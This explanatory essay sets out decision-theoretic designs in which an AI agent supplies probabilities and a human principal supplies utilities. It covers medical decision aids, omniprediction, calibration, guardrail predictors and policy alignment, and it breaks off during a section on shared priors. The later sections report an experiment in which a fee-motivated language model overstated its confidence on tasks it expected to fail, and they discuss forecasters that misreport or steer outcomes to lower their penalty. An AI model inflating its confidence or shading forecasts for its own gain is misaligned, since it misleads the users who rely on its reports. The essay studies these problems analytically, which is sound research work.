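# Combining an expert agent's probabilities with a principal's utilities

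## Beliefs from one party, values from another

Deciding under uncertainty requires judging how likely each outcome is and how much it would matter. These two judgements can come from different people. A patient facing surgery usually gets the odds of success from her surgeon, but decides for herself how much pain she will put up with and what she wants to be able to do afterwards. AI systems could be designed the same way, with the system supplying the probabilities, the person supplying the values, and a standard rule from decision theory combining them to make a choice.

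In economics, a principal is someone who has another party, the agent, act for her. In this design, the expert agent is an AI system or other adviser that knows more about the facts than the principal does, but the decision should still serve her values.

### Expected utility

The rule is to maximise expected utility. An *act* is an option open to the decision-maker. A *state* is a way the world may be, outside her control. An *outcome* is the result of an act in a given state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces these terms with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. The acts are bringing it and leaving it at home, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are being dry but encumbered, dry and unencumbered, and wet.

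Numbers then go on the states and the outcomes. A *probability* between 0 and 1 measures how confident someone is that a state obtains, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. A *utility* measures how far she prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it may lead to, with the probabilities as weights:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

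Here p(s) is the probability of state s, u(a, s) is the utility of what act a leads to in that state, and Σ means adding up over all the states. The best act has the highest total. Suppose the walker gives rain a probability of 0.6 and assigns a utility of 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 to being wet, and 10 to being dry without an umbrella. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better act.

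A principal can have an operation or decline it. She assigns a utility of 100 to a successful operation, 0 to a failed one, and 60 to declining and living with her condition. If the probability of success is p, the operation has an expected utility of 100p, so she should have it when p is above 0.6 and decline when p is below 0.6. She believes p is 0.8, which gives the operation an expected utility of 80, so she would go ahead. Her expert agent, which knows far more about such operations, puts p at 0.4.

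### What a utility of 60 means

Decision theorists now generally treat utility as a measure of preference, including preferences among gambles as well as sure things, rather than of pleasure. Utility also differs from money, because each ducat matters less the more of them one has. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000, while a pauper should not.

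Utilities get their meaning from choices among gambles, which reveal the distances between outcomes as well as their order. The advice can depend on those distances. Suppose the walker's utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10. The order is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes. Casali, Licitra and colleagues (2026), in *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside*, describe a way to measure utilities called the standard gamble. It assigns death a utility of 0, a cure with no lasting damage a utility of 1, and a cure that leaves permanent damage a utility in between. The doctor asks the patient the highest risk of death she would accept to avoid the damage. If her limit is 0.1, she is indifferent between the cure with damage for certain and a gamble with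 a 0.9 chance of the full cure and a 0.1 chance of death, so the cure with damage has a utility of 0.9.

Likewise, the principal's 60 means that she would find declining exactly as good as an operation with a known 60% chance of success. Because that chance is part of a hypothetical question, her answer does not depend on what she thinks her real chances are. In theory, a designer can therefore use her utilities without her probabilities, though in practice the two are hard to separate.

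The principal's preferences among gambles determine her utility scale except for its zero and unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two ways, yet both rank days by warmth in the same order. If we double the principal's utilities and add 50, they become 250, 170 and 50. Declining is then worth 170, while operating is worth 210 at a 0.8 chance of success and 130 at a 0.4 chance, so operating is still the better choice at 0.8 and declining at 0.4. Because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, her 60 can't be compared with somebody else's 60. This isn't a problem here as long as there is a single principal, because only her utilities enter the sum.

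A person's preferences can also differ from his welfare. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives the example of someone who prefers to keep smoking though stopping would on the whole be better for him. A utility function built from his choices would rank smoking above stopping.

### The combined rule

Here p and u are the principal's probabilities and utilities, q is the agent's probabilities, and v is any utilities the agent has of its own. The table compares three rules. Its values for v are hypothetical and represent a hospital system built mainly to avoid failed operations, which assigns 100 to a successful operation, 90 to declining to operate and 0 to a failed operation.

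| Rule | Choose the act with the highest | Operating | Declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal alone | Σ p(s) × u(a, s) | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 60 | operate |
| Agent alone | Σ q(s) × v(a, s) | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 90 | decline |
| Combined | Σ q(s) × u(a, s) | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 60 | decline |

The hospital system alone and the combined rule make the same choice here, but they would not always. If new scans raised the system's estimate to 0.8, the combined rule would switch to operating, with an expected utility of 80 against 60 for declining. The system alone would still decline, 80 against 90, because it would be applying its own strong aversion to failed operations, which the patient does not share.

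People often let an agent decide using its own probabilities and utilities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of clients who hand their investments to an adviser despite disliking the fees, and argues that this makes sense when the adviser's competence outweighs the difference in aims. The combined rule is meant to use the adviser's competence while pursuing the client's aims.

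The combined rule does not use the principal's 0.8. An equal average of the two estimates would be exactly 0.6 and leave the two acts tied. She may well reject a decision that gives her own belief no weight. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses the same divergence in assistance games, which are models of an AI system that has to work out a person's preferences and serve them. It explains that a system that forms its own beliefs and infers only the person's "tastes" may decide differently from her even when it has the tastes exactly right.

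The formula makes two further assumptions. The first is that q is what the agent believes. Whether this holds for language models is an open empirical question, and *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of whether the beliefs these models state fit the way they act. The second is that an act is worth the probability-weighted average of its utilities. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on rivals to expected utility, calls this principle an "aggregation norm" and separates it from the theory's other two parts, the utility function and the probability function. The principal supplies the utility function and the agent supplies the probability function, but the norm comes from whoever designed the system, and the principal may not share it.

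### Before the outcome and after it

Suppose the combined rule prevails and she declines. Later it emerges that the operation would have worked. Was declining a mistake?

Judged *ex post*, after the uncertainty is gone, declining was wrong because the operation would have worked, and she has 60 when she could have had 100. If the operation had been bound to fail, declining would have been right, since it would have left her with 60 instead of 0. These judgements need no probabilities, so the principal and the agent cannot disagree about them as long as both use her utilities. They disagree only *ex ante*, about what to do before anyone knows the outcome. Declining forgoes 40 if the operation would have worked and saves 60 if it would have failed. On average, declining is better by 20 under the agent's probabilities and worse by 20 under hers.

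Her *ex ante preference* is what she prefers before the uncertainty is resolved, given her own beliefs and utilities. Here, she prefers the operation. In Mongin's account, utilities and probabilities are the reasons behind such a preference. The combined rule keeps her utilities but replaces her probabilities with the expert's.

A decision that was good when it was made can turn out badly, and a reckless one can turn out well, so a single result is poor evidence about whether someone chose well. It is also poor evidence about who had the better probabilities, which takes many cases to establish.

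### Why split the authority this way

Given many cases, though, probabilities can be tested against outcomes in a way that utilities cannot. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If 40 out of 100 comparable operations succeed, a forecaster who said 0.4 every time scores 0.24 and one who said 0.8 every time scores 0.40. The two can therefore be compared without relying on their credentials or confidence.

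AI systems do well on tests of this kind. ForecastBench, a running benchmark of questions about real future events, uses a variant of the score that runs from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. In the summer of 2026 several systems on it were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so it relies partly on extrapolation. A contest with new human forecasts had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance and down from 20 points in the second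 quarter of 2025.

To decide on an act, however, the principal needs a forecast of what will happen *if* she chooses it, which differs from forecasting an election or a share price. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts such conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are also hard to score, because a patient who declines an operation never finds out whether it would have worked. The case for using the agent's probabilities is therefore strongest where many similar people have chosen the same act and someone has recorded the outcomes.

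No later event can prove the patient's 60 for declining wrong, or the 30 that another patient in the same condition might give it, because neither number is a prediction. *Autonomy Amuck*, a critical review in The New Republic, recounts the medical ethicist Robert Veatch's view that treatment must allow for each patient's own system of beliefs and values, on which a physician cannot be an authority. The combined rule adopts only the part about values. A doctor may know a patient well and guess her priorities correctly, but that does not give the doctor the standing to set them. Her authority over her own ends does not depend on skill, so she keeps it even if she is a bad forecaster.

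A patient who prefers not to decide still supplies the values. In *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians*, Elwyn, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2025) contrast a 35-year-old researcher with breast cancer, who will typically expect information and autonomy, with a 77-year-old pensioner with lung cancer, who might prefer guidance. They advise that a clinician may recommend a treatment to someone like the pensioner, but only after learning what matters to him.

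### The doctor's odds and the patient's priorities

Medicine has used the combined rule for decades under the name of decision analysis, and the reasoning is familiar to surgeons. *Applying Evidence-Based Medicine Principles to Hip Fracture Management* notes that the medical literature can list the treatments, their possible outcomes and how likely each outcome is, but that this is not enough to choose a treatment, because someone also has to judge what the outcomes are worth.

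One British trial applied the rule almost exactly. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes a laptop program for pregnant women who had had one caesarean section and were choosing how to give birth this time. Each woman read descriptions of the possible outcomes for her and the baby and rated each one from 0 to 1 by marking a line. The program combined her ratings with probabilities from a decision tree she could not see, then printed the option with the highest expected utility. Because the women marked a line instead of choosing among gambles, their ratings only roughly approximated utilities in the strict sense.

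*Two decision aids for mode of delivery* (Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues, 2007) reported modest results from 742 women. Women who used the program that made a recommendation felt less conflicted about the decision than women with ordinary care, by 4.0 points on a 100-point scale. The protocol had counted differences of about 5 points or more as important. Conflict was 6.2 points lower than with ordinary care among women whose program showed them the probabilities but recommended nothing. Vaginal births were more common with the recommendation than with ordinary care, 37% against 30%, though a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

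Casali and colleagues, who want doctors to use decision analysis more, would not be surprised that the plain probabilities did at least as well. They write that no patient would accept or refuse an amputation just because of an expected-utility calculation, even one that used her own utilities. They think it is generally more useful to show the patient how likely each outcome is under each treatment and let her weigh them, while the doctor uses the utility calculation to check that the shared decision is consistent. The probabilities still come from the expert, but the principal in the running example would see the 0.4 and have to decide what to make of it, whereas the combined rule would simply use it.

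## Systems that take probabilities from a model and values from a person

For the caesarean trial, researchers had to draw a decision tree and find the probability of each branch for a single kind of decision. A language model can draft such a tree for almost any decision a person describes. Several groups have built or proposed systems that get their probabilities from a model, and the systems differ in how much they leave to the person.

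### Decision aids built on language models

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision aid built around an ordinary language model. In one case, a farmer has to pick a fruit to plant and wants the highest revenue next year.

| Step | What happens | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A goal in plain words, a list of acts and some background, such as a government market report | The user |
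| States | The model names factors that could affect the goal and a few plausible values for each. A state is one combination of values. | The model |
| Probabilities | The model rates each value on a scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and a program turns the words into numbers | The model, with the designers' conversion table |
| Utilities | The model ranks batches of act-and-state pairs by how well they serve the goal, and a statistical fit turns the rankings into scores | The model, going by the user's goal |
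| Choice | A program averages the scores over sampled states and picks the act with the highest average | Arithmetic |

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 120 farming problems, each with a different set of two to seven fruits, and 120 problems about which share to hold for a month. The right answer was the fruit or share that actually did best. With GPT-4 as its model, the system got 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the share problems right. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger reasoner, got 33.3% and 35.0% when it answered the questions directly. Both models are now long out of date.

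The probabilities added little accuracy for two of the three models. When Liu and colleagues gave every value of a factor the same probability, GPT-4's accuracy in a smaller version of the farming test fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, and Gemini 1.5's from 47.5% to 45.8%. Claude 3's fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%. For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, most of the benefit seems to have come from having to consider each act in many possible futures.

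The utilities are further from the combined rule than they may appear in the table, because the user never states them. GPT-4's rankings agreed with human ones 70.4% of the time, close to the 77.5% agreement among the humans, but those humans were the researchers themselves, and the goals were revenue and investment return, which leave little room for differences in taste. A patient who writes "I want to get better" has not told the model whether declining the operation is worth 60 to her or 30. The spacing of the scores also depends on how consistently the model ranks one pair above another, whereas the spacing of real utilities comes from choices among gambles. A designer who wanted the combined rule would replace the model's scores with the patient's own answers to the standard gamble.

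In more recent work, the payoffs usually come from outside the model, and researchers ask whether the model applies them. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses prompts that require a model to estimate a probability and then calculate the expected value of each choice from the costs and payoffs in the case. In one worked example, a sure loss of 50 is better than a 0.2 chance of losing 300, because that risk costs 60 on average.

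Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models follow such instructions. They used 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and forecasts of social science experiments. They stated the same trade-off in three ways, telling the model that it should act if the probability is above 20%, that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins 4 or loses 1. Anyone maximising expected value would treat these alike. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra nearly did. The weaker Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B did not, and weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was presented as a bet. A user of such a model could state her utilities exactly and still get a decision that does not follow from them.

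This is a reason to ask the model only for a probability and let a program do the rest. That works if the stated probability captures the model's relevant information. For the best models, Smolin and Wilder could predict decisions from that one number over 90% as well as from all the model's other answers. Similarly, in the medical tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, stated probabilities often missed information that the models' choices reflected, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. If the model makes the choice, its own attitude to risk also affects the result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or refused contracts roughly in line with their own stated chances of success, but each had its own degree of risk aversion.

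A model may not have one fixed probability for a case, though. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. The *q* in the combined rule therefore depends on design choices, such as whether to use one run or average many.

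### One predictor for every user's values

Developers usually train a predictor to minimise one *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each combination of action and outcome. A loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so training on one loss builds one set of values into the system. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposed training a single predictor that people with many different loss functions could use without going back to the data.

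To define this, let x be what is known about a case, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The loss from taking action t when the outcome is y is ℓ(y, t). For any probability p, let k_ℓ(p) be the action with the lowest expected loss if the event has probability p. Now take a family L of loss functions and a class C of rules, each of which turns x directly into an action. A predictor p is an (L, C, ε)-*omnipredictor* if, for every ℓ in L,

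E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε

where E is the average over the population of cases. In words, whichever loss function in the family a user brings, acting on the predictor's probability costs her on average at most ε more than the best rule in C, even if someone had chosen that rule especially for her.

The developer supplies p without knowing ℓ, and the user supplies ℓ. Choosing the best action from p and ℓ takes no new data. At a forecast of 0.4, the principal, who values declining the operation at 60, should decline it, while a patient who values declining at 30 should have it. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) notes that for a user whose loss is the squared difference between y and t, the best action is to report the probability itself.

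According to *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), true probabilities would be an omnipredictor for every loss function and every class of rules, but learning them is usually infeasible. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) recounts that efficient algorithms can produce omnipredictors without them for all losses that are convex in the action and do not change too steeply. The choice about the operation qualifies because its expected loss is linear in the probability of operating.

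The guarantee is only relative to the rules in C, so if those rules are all poor, the predictor may be poor too. It also holds on average over the population, so it does not cover any individual patient.

### Calibration

The original way to achieve omniprediction is a strict form of *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 0.4 happen 40% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

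A system that tells 100 patients their operations have a 0.4 chance of success is calibrated if 40 of the operations would succeed. Suppose 50 of the patients have strong hearts and a 0.7 chance, and the other 50 have weak hearts and a 0.1 chance. A second system that tells each patient the figure for her group is also calibrated, but it is more useful. If every patient values success at 100, failure at 0 and declining at 60, everyone declines with the first system, for an average of 60. With the second, the patients with strong hearts have the operation, for an average of 70, and the rest decline, so the overall average is 65. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first system and 0.15 for the second. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) likewise warns that a lower calibration error need not mean a lower Brier score.

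The harm from a calibration error depends on the user. Suppose the system says 0.4 but only 20 of the 100 operations would succeed. Patients who value declining at 60 decline anyway and lose nothing, but those who value it at 30 have the operation and average 20 instead of 30. A predictor meant to serve everyone therefore has to be right at every probability threshold where someone's decision might change.

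*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of patients. A predictor is calibrated if the probability it gives a case equals the average chance of the outcome in that case's group. The weakest form puts everyone in one group, and the ideal form makes each case its own group. A predictor that is calibrated for several groupings at once is *multicalibrated*, the property the omniprediction researchers used. Some groupings depend on information the system doesn't have, such as what a doctor has learned about a patient over years of care. Merging the doctor's judgement with the model's forecast does not fully solve this, and the paper proves that two existing merging methods fail to preserve the human's calibration.

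### Predictors that only estimate harm

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with a narrower role in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The Scientist AI could, for example, serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an act proposed by another AI agent would cause harm. The act would be blocked if the estimate was above a threshold. People would decide what counts as harm and set the threshold. The paper is a research plan without a working system, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the system.

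Setting the threshold is a utility judgement. Suppose allowing an act brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss H if it causes harm, and blocking it brings 0. Allowing it is better when the probability of harm is below B / (B + H), so a threshold of 1% treats the harm as 99 times as bad as the benefit is good. That may be right for an agent booking hotels, but it would stop an operation with a 5% risk of death that a very ill patient would gladly accept. A threshold expresses the principal's values much more crudely than their utilities do, and it works well only if people set it separately for different kinds of act.

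### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the agent acts, and the person does not have to write down her utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes the standard version, in which a human and a robot share the human's utility function but only she knows it. The robot starts out uncertain about this function and learns about it from her behaviour. She supplies the utilities indirectly, and the robot supplies probabilities for both the states of the world and her possible utilities.

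Uncertainty about a patient's values gives the agent a reason to ask about them. Suppose the agent puts the chance of a successful operation at 0.4. Success is worth 100 to the patient and failure 0, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to value declining at 60 or at 30. Without asking, it declines, because declining has an expected value of 45 and operating 40. If it asks first, it declines when her answer is 60 and operates when her answer is 30, for an average of 50. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless it lowers her utility by more than 5. Similar reasoning underlies the off-switch game, in which the robot may leave the final decision to the human.

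The agent keeps its own beliefs about the world. In the paper's example, an online retailer can refund a customer immediately or ask for the product back first. If refunding a liar costs 20 euros, return shipping costs 2 euros, and only money matters, then asking for the product back is worthwhile when the chance that the customer is lying is above 0.1. An employee who puts that chance at 0.3 would ask for the product, while an agent that has seen the customer's record and puts it at 0.05 would refund. The employee's choices reflect her beliefs as well as her values, which makes it harder to learn her utilities by watching her.

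### How good the forecasts are

These designs work well only if the model's probabilities are accurate. On ForecastBench, AI systems do best against superforecasters on questions that a program generates from data series, which suit a system that can look up a lot of data. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions. Questions from prediction platforms more often call for judgement about one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on those questions. In the earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that the models would catch up in November 2026.

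Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the use of human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026. The Metaculus contest does not have this problem. In its spring round, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, according to Metaculus. By the summer, Wilson reports, only four did. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which left the teams nearly level on average.

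Calibration depends on the subject. The probabilities for football matches in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) showed no consistent bias. Two of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) beat the human tester's Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions, and several did worse than a calibrated guesser would. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Models can be much worse at predicting their own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of settling each one. Over 87 problems, its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only 9, or 10%. Its ranking was still informative, since a conjecture it settled had a 71% chance of having received a higher estimate than one it did not settle. A person could sensibly use these estimates to decide which problem to give the model first, but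 should not use them in an expected-utility calculation to decide whether an attempt is worth the money.

### When the agent has a stake in the answer

A forecaster may know the right probability but report a different one. A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its real belief. Under the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that believes the chance is 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.4 and 0.25 for reporting 0.3 or 0.5.

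The guarantee fails when the forecast affects whether there is an outcome to score. Suppose the agent believes the operation has a 0.65 chance of success, and the patient will have it only if she hears a number above 0.6. If the agent reports 0.65, she has the operation and the agent expects a penalty of 0.2275. If it reports 0.55, she declines and the agent gets no penalty.

*Decision scoring rules* deal with this. Chen and colleagues designed versions in which the decision-maker takes every option with some probability and scales up the score when she takes an unlikely one. Suppose the patient operates with probability 0.9 after a forecast above 0.6 and with probability 0.1 after a lower one, and divides the penalty by the probability she used. The agent's expected penalty is still 0.2275 for the truthful report of 0.65, but it is now 0.2375 for a report of 0.55, so the agent does better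 by telling the truth. Software choosing which web page to show can randomise like this, but a surgeon can hardly operate on a tenth of the patients who have good reason to decline. If the agent also gains from one of the options, the scoring must cancel that gain, which requires knowing how large it is.

Users of commercial AI systems seldom set the rewards. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model a user who decides, for each task, whether to do the work herself or pay an AI agent a fee that is due even if it fails. The agent reports high or low confidence, and she sees how well it does only when she hires it. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game. If she believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, and the agent's reputation would not suffer. An agent interested in fees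 could then claim high confidence on hard tasks, so she would be wrong to believe it.

They also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that its reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Even a user who fully understood what the agent was doing could not have recovered most of that loss, because the reports no longer separated easy tasks from hard ones. The experiment explicitly gave the model an incentive, so it does not measure how often deployed systems behave this way. But it shows that good calibration on a benchmark, where the model has nothing to gain from its answer, is weak evidence about a system whose maker profits when people say yes.

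### When a forecast changes the outcome

An honest forecast can also be a problem if it affects the outcome. Suppose a hospital gives more nursing and physiotherapy to patients with good odds. If the system forecasts a chance of success above 0.5, the patient gets the extra care and her chance is 0.7. Otherwise she doesn't, and her chance is 0.4. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 would therefore both be accurate. If declining the operation is worth 60 to her, the first forecast leads her to have it and the second leads her to decline.

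Both forecasts are accurate, so the system needs another criterion to choose between them. A system that minimizes its expected penalty would choose 0.7, since its expected Brier score is 0.21, against 0.24 for 0.4. That suits her, but only by luck. If the two accurate forecasts had been 0.4 and 0.1, the same system would have chosen 0.1, with an expected penalty of 0.09. It would have made her odds worse because an outcome with a probability of 0.1 is easier to predict than one with a probability of 0.4.

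Armstrong and O'Rorke, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), suggest scoring a forecaster only in cases where nobody reads its forecast. This removes the incentive to steer events, but the forecast then predicts how the patient would do if nobody had seen her odds. She wants to know what will happen once she and the hospital have read them. The alternative is to treat publishing a forecast as an act like any other and choose it according to her utilities.

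### Values inside the probabilities

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave values to others. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin should require far more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

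Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses and let other people act on them, without accepting or rejecting the hypotheses themselves. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. An omnipredictor is an algorithmic version of this proposal. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and answered that stating a probability of 0.4 already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.4. Jeffrey denied this, since someone can be 40% confident of something without accepting any claim about what the probability is.

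Jeffrey seems right about the last step, because a predictor that gives probabilities does not need to know anyone's threshold. Rudner's argument is stronger earlier, when someone decides how to produce the number. The philosopher Heather Douglas made this case in 2000 with studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to classify ambiguous liver slides, and leaning toward cancer risked false alarms while leaning away from it risked missed cancers. AI developers make similar choices when they decide what number "somewhat likely" stands for, as in DeLLMa, or which groups a predictor must be calibrated for. In the hospital example, the choice of groups determines whether patients with strong hearts learn that their chance is 0.7.

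Combining a model's probabilities with a person's values most easily goes wrong when the system builds caution into the probabilities. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues suggest judging a proposed act by a cautious theory among those the evidence leaves plausible, rather than by the average of them all. That may be sensible for a guardrail against catastrophe. But suppose a system advising the patient used the same method, and its evidence left two theories plausible. One has a probability of 0.6 and gives the operation a 0.7 chance of success. The other has a probability of 0.4 and gives it a 0.5 chance. The weighted average is 0.62, at which she should have the operation, but the cautious theory gives 0.5, at which she would decline. Her utilities already reflect how much she minds a failed operation, so using the cautious figure would count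 that risk twice.

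## Decisions the principal would reject

Replacing an estimate of 0.62 with a cautious 0.5 changes the patient's decision because the two figures fall on opposite sides of 0.6, the probability at which operating and declining are equally good for her. Likewise, the combined rule will make a choice she would not have made herself when the expert's probability and her own fall on opposite sides of 0.6.

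### The threshold

Take a yes-or-no decision whose result depends on whether some event happens. Let B be what the principal gains by acting if the event happens, and H what she loses by acting if it doesn't. If she gives the event a probability of p, she should act when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

p > t, where t = H / (B + H)

The number t is her threshold probability. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues credit the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to find how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense (*The threshold model revisited*, 2018). In the running example B is 40 and H is 60, so t is again 0.6.

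The threshold t depends only on utilities, and the combined rule uses the principal's, so she and the agent apply the same threshold to different probabilities. Their choices differ exactly when t lies between her probability p and the agent's probability q, however large or small the gap between p and q. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.65, both choose to operate, but if p is 0.61 and q is 0.59, they make opposite choices.

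*Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the threshold varies from patient to patient. Suppose all the patients at a hospital put the probability at 0.8 and the agent puts it at 0.4. A patient who values declining at 30 has the operation under either probability, and one who values it at 90 declines under either. Only patients who place a value between 40 and 80 on declining would reject the agent's choice. If the patients' values were spread evenly from 0 to 100, 40% of patients would reject it.

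Adding options can add thresholds at which the best choice changes. Suppose the surgeon can also offer a milder operation, worth 85 if it succeeds and 40 if it fails, with the same chance of success as the full one. Declining is now best if that chance is below about 0.44, the milder operation is best between 0.44 and 0.73, and the full operation is best above that. A principal who puts the chance at 0.8 and an agent that puts it at 0.7 would both have chosen the full operation before, but now the agent would choose the milder one.

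The threshold also gives the loss each party expects from the other's choice, since acting is better than not acting by (B + H)(p − t). In the running example both losses are 20, which is 100 × (0.8 − 0.6) for the principal and 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) for the agent. They are equal only because 0.6 is midway between 0.4 and 0.8. If the agent's estimate were 0.55, it would expect a loss of just 5 from operating, while the principal would still expect a loss of 20 from declining. The combined rule would still recommend declining, because it does not use her estimate of the loss.

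### Value learning and policy alignment

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued in *Policy Alignment* (2018) that an agent can know a person's utilities perfectly and still not do what she would want. A *value-learning* agent follows the combined rule, maximising her utilities under its own beliefs. A *policy-alignment* agent instead does what she would want it to do, judged by her beliefs as well as her utilities.

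In the notation used so far, with p for her probabilities, q for the agent's and u for her utilities, the designs choose the act a with the highest value of these sums:

Value learning: Σ q(s | R(e) = a) × u(s)

Policy alignment: Σ p(s | R(e) = a) × u(s)

Here e is the agent's epistemic state, everything it has observed and worked out, and R(e) = a means that the agent takes act a in that state. The bar means "given that". Each s is now a complete account of how the world turns out, including what the agent did, so u depends on s alone. Both sums are expectations of the principal's utility given that R(e) = a. The first uses the agent's probabilities, and the second uses the principal's.

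Under policy alignment, the principal judges what the agent should do if it comes to be in state e, and she can do that without having seen what the agent has seen. The policy she prefers can therefore differ from the choice she would make on her own. Suppose she believes the operation has a 0.8 chance of success, and that a scan would show a shadow in 10% of the cases where it would succeed and 60% of those where it would fail. She then expects a shadow 20% of the time, made up of 8% in which the operation would succeed and 12% in which it would fail. In those cases operating contributes 0.08 × 100 = 8 to her expected utility, and declining contributes 0.2 × 60 = 12. She therefore wants the agent to decline if it finds a shadow and to operate if it doesn't. She expects 84 from this policy, against 80 from operating whatever the scan shows.

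A reader of Demski's post argued that an agent that knows the winning lottery numbers, but has no chance to explain how, should surely buy the ticket even if the principal would normally think that a waste of money. Demski replied that a policy-alignment agent will buy if the principal considers it well calibrated about lottery tickets, because she will then like the policy of buying when it is confident, but it won't buy if she thinks it tends to be wrong about them.

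### Evidence that only the agent has

The scan illustrates the first source of disagreement, evidence that the agent has and the principal lacks. Without the scan, the principal would operate. An agent that combines its own probabilities with her utilities puts the chance of success at 0.4 after finding a shadow, and declines to operate. A policy-alignment agent also declines, because she would read a shadow the same way. Demski expects the two designs to agree in most cases, with a policy-alignment agent mostly acting as if it had updated on its evidence.

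Such a disagreement can also disappear if she hears what the agent has found. Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a later result by Scott Aaronson that bounds how many messages two such people need to come close to agreement, and the bound does not depend on how many states the world might be in.

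### Different priors on the same evidence

Aumann's theorem requires the parties to share a *prior*, the probabilities they hold before taking the evidence into account. Nayebi calls this a very strong assumption for people and AI systems, and unlikely to hold even between two people.

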